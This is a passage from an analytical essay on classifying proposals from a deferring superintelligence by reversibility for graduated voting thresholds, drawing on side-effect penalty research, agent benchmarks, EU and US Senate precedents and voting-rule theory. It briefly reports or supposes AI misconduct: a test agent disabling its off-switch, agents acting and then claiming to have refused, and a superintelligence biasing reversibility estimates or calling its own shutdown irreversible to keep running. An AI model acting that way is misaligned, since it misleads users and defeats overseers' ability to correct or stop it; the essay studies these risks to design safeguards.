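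The larger worry is about actions without precedent. If people have reversed 300 comparable actions without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 successes without a failure, and the first self-replicating probe would have no comparable record. Voters would have to rely on the superintelligence's own model of what will happen, and its good record on ordinary cases might not carry over to a strange one. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it does not recognize as irreversible unless it has trusted information about the tool. The same default would be sensible for unprecedented proposals, but many of the actions that make a superintelligence useful would then need the highest level of agreement.

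### How AI researchers have measured reversibility

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed several ways for an AI agent to estimate how much its actions would reduce its later options. They worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If the designers reward it only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path.

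In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward. To calculate it, they first define how reachable one state of the world is from another. If the agent needs N steps to get there, the reachability is γ^N, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and five steps, it is 0.59. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. A lower γ works like a tighter time limit.

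The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states. For simplicity, this example sets γ to 1. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight states. If it breaks one, it loses the four states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, only one state is left and the penalty is 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

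Krakovna and colleagues also found that the choice of baseline can cause strange behaviour. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. In another, the agent is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. They propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and simulating what follows from both. Classifiers for a world electorate face the same choice of baseline. If they compare a proposal's outcome with the world on the day of the vote, they may count changes that were coming anyway as its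 effects.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures an action's effect on achievable goals rather than reachable states. The designers give the agent extra goals, which can be random. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do after taking the action and after waiting instead. It adds up the differences, divides by its total ability when waiting, and multiplies by a caution setting, λ.

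For example, suppose the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three extra goals if it waits, and 7, 6 and 6 if it acts. The differences add up to 5, which is divided by 20, the total score for waiting, to give 0.25. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty is about 0.17. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that makes itself harder to switch off becomes better able to pursue most goals. In a test on a small grid, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that preserving the ability to do many arbitrary things also preserves the ability to do what people turn out to want, at least in very simple worlds.

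The method did badly with delayed effects. In one test, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the off-switch, and the version that looked only one step ahead disabled it. If the only extra goal is to stay switched on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 at the settings Turner and colleagues used, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty reflects this difference of 1, although the agent would have lost nearly all of the 250 if it had been shut down. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating further ahead. For a gene drive whose harm appears after thirty years, the simulation would have to extend at least thirty years.

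Another difficulty is that designers have to choose λ, which sets the level of caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ as results come in, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is useful for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. It is much less reassuring for permanent decisions about a whole planet, because the first bad outcome may leave no chance to adjust λ.

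A method that Grinsztajn and colleagues published in 2021 estimates reversibility by training a program to guess which of two moments in a recording came first. The program soon learns that whole vases come before broken ones, but it can't tell whether an open door came before a closed one, so it treats the door as reversible. *POLAR* (2026) counts this among the methods that made reversibility a matter of degree. But Shaik and Venkataraman point out that the method fails once everything has stopped moving. A cube lying out of reach on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next, and so does a cube resting safely on the table. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also reports that such estimates depend heavily on context and do harm when the agent has no way of going back. And since the method learns from recordings, it is of little use for judging actions that nobody has taken.

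### Whether AI agents recognize permanent actions

More recent studies have tested language-model agents, which operate websites, files and accounts for their users. These agents are far less capable than a superintelligence, but the studies show which kinds of mistakes occur.

For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled the risk of 4,939 actions on 193 websites. "High-risk" actions were those with significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email. OpenAI's o3 recognized between 26% and 51% of them, depending on the test set and on whether it saw a screenshot or text. A small model recognized at most 22% before training on the labelled examples and between 67% and 90% afterwards. After training, it did worst on social and entertainment sites, which the training had left out. The models tested without this training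 date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the drop on unfamiliar kinds of website suggests that models may also misjudge the risk of unprecedented actions.

Shaik and Venkataraman found a similar limit when they asked a vision-language model whether a robot could recover from the situation in an image. The model did barely better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features did very well, so the features contained the relevant information, but the model's answers didn't reflect it. Such classifiers failed to transfer to a very different kind of task, however.

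An agent may also recognize a danger and still act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single detail. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. For high-stakes actions, scores ranged from 7% to 53%. When they should have held back, models did so on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, so they were no more careful when they could do damage. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted and then claimed to have refused. Liu and colleagues tested models available in spring 2026 and ran each task once per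 model, so small differences between models mean little.

People are not reliably better than AI agents at predicting whether an action can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize the effects beforehand. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 software tools with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions. His ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools, and in 67 of the 73 disagreements he rated the tool's effects as harder to reverse. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a co-author, so his ratings don't establish which labels were right. But many of the disagreements came from assumptions, such as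 whether outsiders would see the change or who could undo it, and a world electorate would have to settle those questions too.

Even a correct label of "reversible" or "irreversible" may apply only in some circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If closing a tab is hard to label, a single label for "gene drive" or "climate intervention" is unlikely to be much use.

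Two studies suggest that agents can get better at predicting what their actions will do. *SeerGuard* (2026) trained a fairly small model to predict the results of actions on a phone, and it was right 76% of the time, compared with 61% and 65% for two much larger general models. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) has an agent predict what an action will do, list specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and test each one before acting. This did better than the stronger methods that mainly look for confirmation. A classifier could test a claim that an action is reversible in the same way. But the tests must not themselves change anything, and there may be few such tests for an action that would transform a whole society.

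### Five missed and 495 false alarms

Suppose the superintelligence submits 10,000 proposals, 1% of them permanent, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about each kind.

| | Flagged as permanent | Passed as reversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually permanent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Actually reversible | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Five permanent actions go to a simple majority vote, and 84% of the proposals that face a higher threshold don't need one. That share is high even with a fairly accurate classifier because permanent actions are rare. If the classifier recognized only 67% of permanent actions, as the trained WebGuard model did with high-risk actions on unfamiliar kinds of website, 33 would go to a simple majority vote.

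If all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad, the five misses do more total harm than the false alarms only when one miss is more than 99 times as bad as one false alarm. But many mistakes do no harm. A miss does harm only if a bad proposal passes with less support than the higher threshold requires, and a false alarm does harm only if a good proposal wins a majority but falls short of that threshold.

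Misses are worse than false alarms when the permanent harm is very large and people can correct a false alarm quickly. If one of the five is a constitution that nobody can ever amend, missing it could easily do more harm than delaying a hundred useful reforms by a year each. False alarms are worse when waiting does serious harm, as with the ageing treatment, or when the permanent actions are minor, like felling an old tree.

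Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, accepting that some alarms will be false. But he also warns, in *Paralyzing Principle*, that being cautious about everything forbids every step, including doing nothing.

Officials can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a more cautious classifier catches 99% of permanent actions but also flags 20% of reversible ones. Misses fall from 5 to 1, while false alarms rise from 495 to 1,980. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 371 times as bad as a false alarm. People may also stop reading warnings carefully if they get too many. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, their system would have asked for approval 1,904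 times.

A second, slower review of the 590 flagged proposals would cut the false alarms to about 25 if it were also right 95% of the time and made its mistakes independently. But it would also clear about five permanent actions that the first check had caught, doubling the misses to about ten. Reviewers should therefore demand stronger evidence to clear a proposal than to flag it. The calculation also assumes that nobody disguises or splits a permanent proposal to get it through. If both checks rely on the superintelligence's own predictions, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

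## Who classifies actions, and how the rule can be evaded or changed

A proposal with 60% support passes under the schedule if it is classified as reversible and fails in any other class. Both sides may then gain more from fighting over the classification than from persuading voters. Messner and Polborn set a single threshold for good and bad projects partly because a rule that varied with the type of project would "unavoidably lead to conflicts of interpretation". Reversibility may be a little easier to check than how much people gain or lose, but people who want a lower threshold can still try to describe the action in a way that qualifies for one.

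### How the EU kept Russian assets frozen without unanimity

In 2022, the European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets, now worth about €210 billion, most of them held by the Belgian firm Euroclear. The freeze was a foreign-policy sanction, so all 27 governments had to renew it every six months, and Hungary had threatened to refuse. On 12 December 2025, the Council, where the governments vote, used a different power to ban transfers of the assets. That power, Article 122 of the EU's main operating treaty, covers measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban but could not block it.

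The European Commission argued that the ban protected the EU's economic stability and so had a different aim from the sanctions. In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp reply that the new ban is almost identical to the old one and that the regulation "effectively reclassifies" a sanction. EU courts look at a measure's main purpose, and Leichsenring and Popp think this one's was plainly foreign policy. They admit that the EU's top court has not ruled directly on where foreign policy ends and Article 122 begins. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the ban but reportedly put on record that it should not become a precedent (Kreilinger, *Article 122 TFEU*, 2025).

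Russia's central bank challenged the regulation at the EU's General Court in February 2026, arguing among other things that the Council had needed a unanimous vote (Kyiv Independent, *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*, 2026). Hungary brought its own case (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26*, 2026). In October 2026, ten months after the vote, the court was still deciding who could take part in the bank's case. It let 12 governments, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join on the Council's side, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (*EU Court Expands the Parties in the Case on Frozen Bank of Russia Assets*, 2026).

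Kreilinger expects that if the court annulled the regulation over its legal basis, it would probably keep the regulation's effects in place. A late ruling is acceptable for a freeze but would be useless for the probes, so a challenge to a classification has to be settled before the action starts.

The classification of an action can also determine whether a court may rule on it. In September 2026, the General Court (2026) dismissed Hungary's challenge to a related decision, which gave revenue from the frozen assets to Ukraine's armed forces. The court held that it lacked jurisdiction because the decision followed directly from foreign-policy choices.

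*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) calls the ban "temporary, reversible and under periodic review", and the Commission must review it every year. But the ban is due to end only when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. Previously, one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Ending it now requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, so four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can keep it in place.

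The new threshold may be better if permanence is the only test. If the freeze lapsed, Russia could withdraw the money and the EU would probably never get it back, whereas a continued freeze can still be lifted later. The old rule let a single government bring about the less reversible outcome. The stronger complaint is about how the threshold changed. Under the EU treaties, moving foreign-policy decisions from unanimity to a qualified majority itself requires unanimity.

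### How the US Senate got around its 60-vote rule

The written rules of the US Senate require 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most matters, and two thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. In November 2013, Republicans were using the 60-vote rule to block several of President Obama's nominees. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, claimed that a simple majority was enough to end debate on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer rejected the claim, as the text required. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which can overrule the presiding officer by simple majority and did so by 52 votes to 48.

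Republicans did the same for the Supreme Court in April 2017. Neil Gorsuch had 55 votes to end debate on his nomination, five too few. The Senate again overruled the presiding officer by 52 to 48 and confirmed Gorsuch the next day. The Senate did not amend the text of the rule either time.

If a simple majority can overrule the classifier, every threshold in the schedule is really a simple majority. A vote to move a proposal into a lower class should therefore need as much support as the higher class requires.

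The two decisions left the Senate with almost the opposite of a graduated rule. Supreme Court justices serve for life, yet a simple majority can now force a vote on their nominations. Ending debate on ordinary legislation still takes 60 votes, even though a later Congress can repeal it.

In both the Senate and the EU, the majority bypassed the rule after a minority had repeatedly used or threatened a veto. Reid's supporters thought Republicans were blocking qualified nominees to keep seats empty, and most EU governments thought Hungary was obstructing a policy it had approved many times. If 78% of a world electorate kept voting for actions and losing, that majority would be tempted to bypass the rule too.

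### Ten steps that are each easy to undo

Splitting a large action into smaller ones can evade the rule without a dispute over how any one of them is classified. Suppose a deferring superintelligence offers to run ten public services, starting with the power grid, and people vote on each service separately. Each handover has a 95% chance of being undone if people change their minds, so it counts as reversible and needs only a simple majority. If the chances are independent, the chance of being able to undo all ten is only about 60%.

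| Handovers completed | Chance of undoing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

To keep a 95% chance of undoing all ten, each handover would need a chance of about 99.5%.

The chances may not be independent. If the same obstacle, such as a shortage of trained engineers, would prevent every reversal or none, the chance of undoing all ten stays at 95%. If the failures never coincide, it falls to 50%. Each action's chance of being reversed can also drop as the programme goes on. Taking back the power grid is fairly easy at first, but becomes much harder once people no longer run the factories that make its spare parts.

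The time needed to reverse each step also adds up. If each of ten services takes four years to take back, and people have to take them back one at a time, undoing the programme takes forty years. Each step meets the five-year test, but the programme as a whole fails it and should have needed two-thirds agreement.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed something similar three days after the governments froze the Russian assets. Kreilinger reports that Merz said Article 122 would also let a qualified majority use the assets to fund Ukraine. The governments decided to lend Ukraine €90 billion through the EU budget instead. But Leichsenring and Popp describe the frozen assets as security for that loan. If they are right, lifting the freeze would now endanger the loan too, so the freeze has become harder to undo, even though there was no vote on making it so.

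### Catching a programme that arrives in pieces

The most direct remedy is to classify the whole programme. If people announce the programme in advance, they can vote on all of it first. If they don't, the classifier can estimate at each new step how likely it is that people could undo all the steps so far. Suppose an action counts as reversible only if that chance is at least 90%. The first two handovers then need only a simple majority, and the third needs a larger one.

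Someone has to decide which steps belong together. Opponents of a harmless trial in one hospital could call it the first stage of a takeover, and supporters of a takeover could claim that its ten handovers were unrelated. Canada's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with the Senate reforms, and it looked past their wording to their likely effect. A reasonable test is to group steps together if one makes the next harder to refuse or the previous one harder to undo. Supporters of a takeover could still hand over the most important service first, before the running total reaches the limit.

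A simpler remedy is to treat every doubtful case as permanent. This removes the reward for vagueness, but it gives opponents a reason to create doubt. Suppose twenty experts review each proposal and one dissent is enough to make it doubtful. If each expert wrongly dissents on 5% of reversible proposals, independently of the others, 64% of reversible proposals will face the higher threshold. The classifier therefore needs a standard for how much doubt counts, and supporters and opponents will argue about that standard.

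### Choosing an independent classifier

A court or expert panel could classify proposals, as long as the side that wants a particular answer does not choose its members. If a simple majority appoints them, it can pick people who will call the probes reversible. Florida's supreme court stopped requiring unanimous juries for death sentences after a governor had appointed new judges. Requiring a two-thirds vote for each appointment makes the panel harder for one side to control, but a stubborn minority can then keep seats empty.

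Choosing members by lot from a qualified pool avoids both problems. Suppose a panel has nine members and needs six votes to call an action reversible. If 40% of the pool would vote that way on a doubtful proposal, a random panel reaches six votes about 10% of the time. If five votes were enough, the chance would be about 27%. But even when six votes are needed, if supporters can resubmit the proposal to new panels, the chance that at least one of seven panels will call it reversible is just over half. Nobody should therefore be able to ask for a new classification without new evidence.

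The panel also needs enough time. The Council adopted the ban on transfers nine days after the Commission proposed it, before a court could examine its legal basis. A deadline of a few months would suit most proposals, with a faster procedure for emergencies such as an approaching asteroid.

### When new evidence changes the class

New evidence can show that an action is less reversible than people thought. If altered mosquitoes from an island trial turn up on the mainland, the classifier should move the gene drive to a higher class before anyone releases more.

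It is less clear what should happen to an action that has already started. Suppose the shade in orbit has 55% support when scientists discover that folding it away would cause dangerously rapid warming. The shade now belongs in a higher class, but if it needs two thirds to stay up, the operators will have to fold it away and cause that warming. It would be better for a new classification to stop further expansion and leave existing equipment in place while voters choose between keeping the shade and removing it slowly.

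As with flagged proposals, moving an action down a class should take stronger evidence than moving it up.

### When the superintelligence classifies its own proposals

The superintelligence will usually know more than anyone else about how to undo its proposals, which is a reason to let it classify them. But if its developers trained it to produce plans that people approve, it may have learned to favour estimates that put those plans in a lower class.

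A superintelligence's ratings of how reversible its own plans are could be too optimistic even if it were completely honest. Suppose it drafts twenty versions of a plan and submits the one it rates easiest to undo. Each version has a true 80% chance of being undone, but the system's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. On average, the highest of the twenty estimates will be about 95%. The estimates are unbiased before the system chooses among them, but choosing the highest favors versions whose chances it has overestimated. A separate classifier that estimated the chosen version from scratch would get about 80% on average.

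The separate classifier could be another AI system, trained on different data and rewarded for accurate forecasts, not for approved proposals. Opponents of a proposal should also be able to use an equally capable system to argue for a higher class.

People could test some forecasts directly. If the superintelligence claims that human operators could take back control of the power grid, the operators could run it themselves for a month every year. Such drills are expensive and can't test forecasts about the probes, but they would show early whether people were losing the necessary skills.

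One simple safeguard for the superintelligence's own proposals is to accept its word when it calls one permanent and require independent confirmation when it calls one reversible. Proposals that restrict the system need a different rule. If voters wanted to switch it off, it could warn that they might never manage to restart it safely and classify the shutdown as irreversible for everyone. The shutdown would then require unanimity, so a single voter could keep the system running. The rule should say from the start that a simple majority can pause the system or limit its powers, however those actions are classified.

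### What majority may change the thresholds?

Until 2000, a school bond in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement by simple majority. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) reports that Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% and passed with 53.4%, less than a school bond would need even under the new rule.

Barbera and Jackson study which voting rules would survive if people could vote on them. In their model, voters don't yet know what the next proposal will be, only how likely they are to favour a change. Each voter gains 1 if the result goes their way and 0 if it doesn't. A rule that requires s votes for a change is self-stable if there is no other rule that s or more voters prefer to it.

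In one of their examples, six of ten voters are eager for change, with a 99% chance of favouring a given proposal, and four are cautious, with a 1% chance. The eager voters most prefer a threshold of four votes. When exactly four people favour a change, all four are almost certainly eager voters, so each eager voter has about a two-thirds chance of being among them. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters most prefer a threshold of eight.

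| Votes needed | Who could change the rule | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The four cautious voters can raise it | No |
| 5 or 6 | The six eager voters can lower it | No |
| 7 | Nobody, since neither group has seven votes | Yes |
| 8 | Nobody, since the six eager voters are two short | Yes |

Everyone prefers a threshold of four votes to any lower one, and a threshold of eight to any higher one. Simple majority, which is six votes here, does not survive, although it does when all voters are equally likely to favour change.

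Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another example, three of five voters each have a 50% chance of favouring change, and the other two have chances of 37.5% and 18.75%. When the threshold is two votes, the two more cautious voters can raise it to three. The other three voters can then lower it back to two, so the threshold can keep switching forever.

Many constitutions avoid such cycles by setting a separate, higher threshold for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity. If changing it requires only two thirds, it sometimes isn't. In an example with sixteen voters, eleven want a threshold below simple majority, which is just enough votes to adopt it. A self-stable rule would last, but it could still be a bad rule. The higher threshold also has to hold in practice. Barbera and Jackson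 treat the Senate as a body that needs 60 votes to act and 67 to change its rules, but in 2013 it turned out that 51 votes could change them.

Their model also suggests protecting the schedule by requiring as many votes to change a threshold as the threshold itself requires. People who already know how they will vote on a particular proposal would then gain nothing by changing the rule first, because a group large enough to lower the threshold could already pass the proposal. For example, the 78% who want to launch the probes could not lower a 90% threshold.

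Raising a threshold needs a safeguard as well. If 51% of voters could raise the threshold for repealing their favourite laws to 90%, they could protect those laws from almost any later electorate. One answer is to require a change to meet the higher of the old and new thresholds, so that moving from a simple majority to 90% needs 90% support.

The same reasoning applies to adopting the schedule. If repeal takes 90% of the vote, a simple majority seems too little to adopt it, because the schedule has the inertia that Yudkowsky feared. It is still reversible by the tests of time and cost, since people could repeal it in an afternoon at almost no cost. In the extension of Moldovanu and Rosar's model with a discount factor of 0.9, an action that takes 90% to undo should need about 62% to adopt. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that adoption could need well under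 90%.

The schedule's unanimity row is worse, because if changing it takes a unanimous vote, an electorate of billions will never change it, and nobody can opt out of it. Adopting the row would therefore be irreversible for everyone, so under the schedule its adoption would also need a unanimous vote, which would never pass.

A delay could make the schedule easier to change without making it easy to evade. The rule might let two thirds of voters lower any threshold, with the change taking effect ten years later. The US Constitution uses a shorter delay for a similar purpose, postponing any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. The 78% could then vote to lower the threshold today, but they would still need enough support for a launch in ten years' time. A minority that had counted on a lasting veto would get only a ten-year wait, and would probably vote against adopting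 the schedule on those terms.
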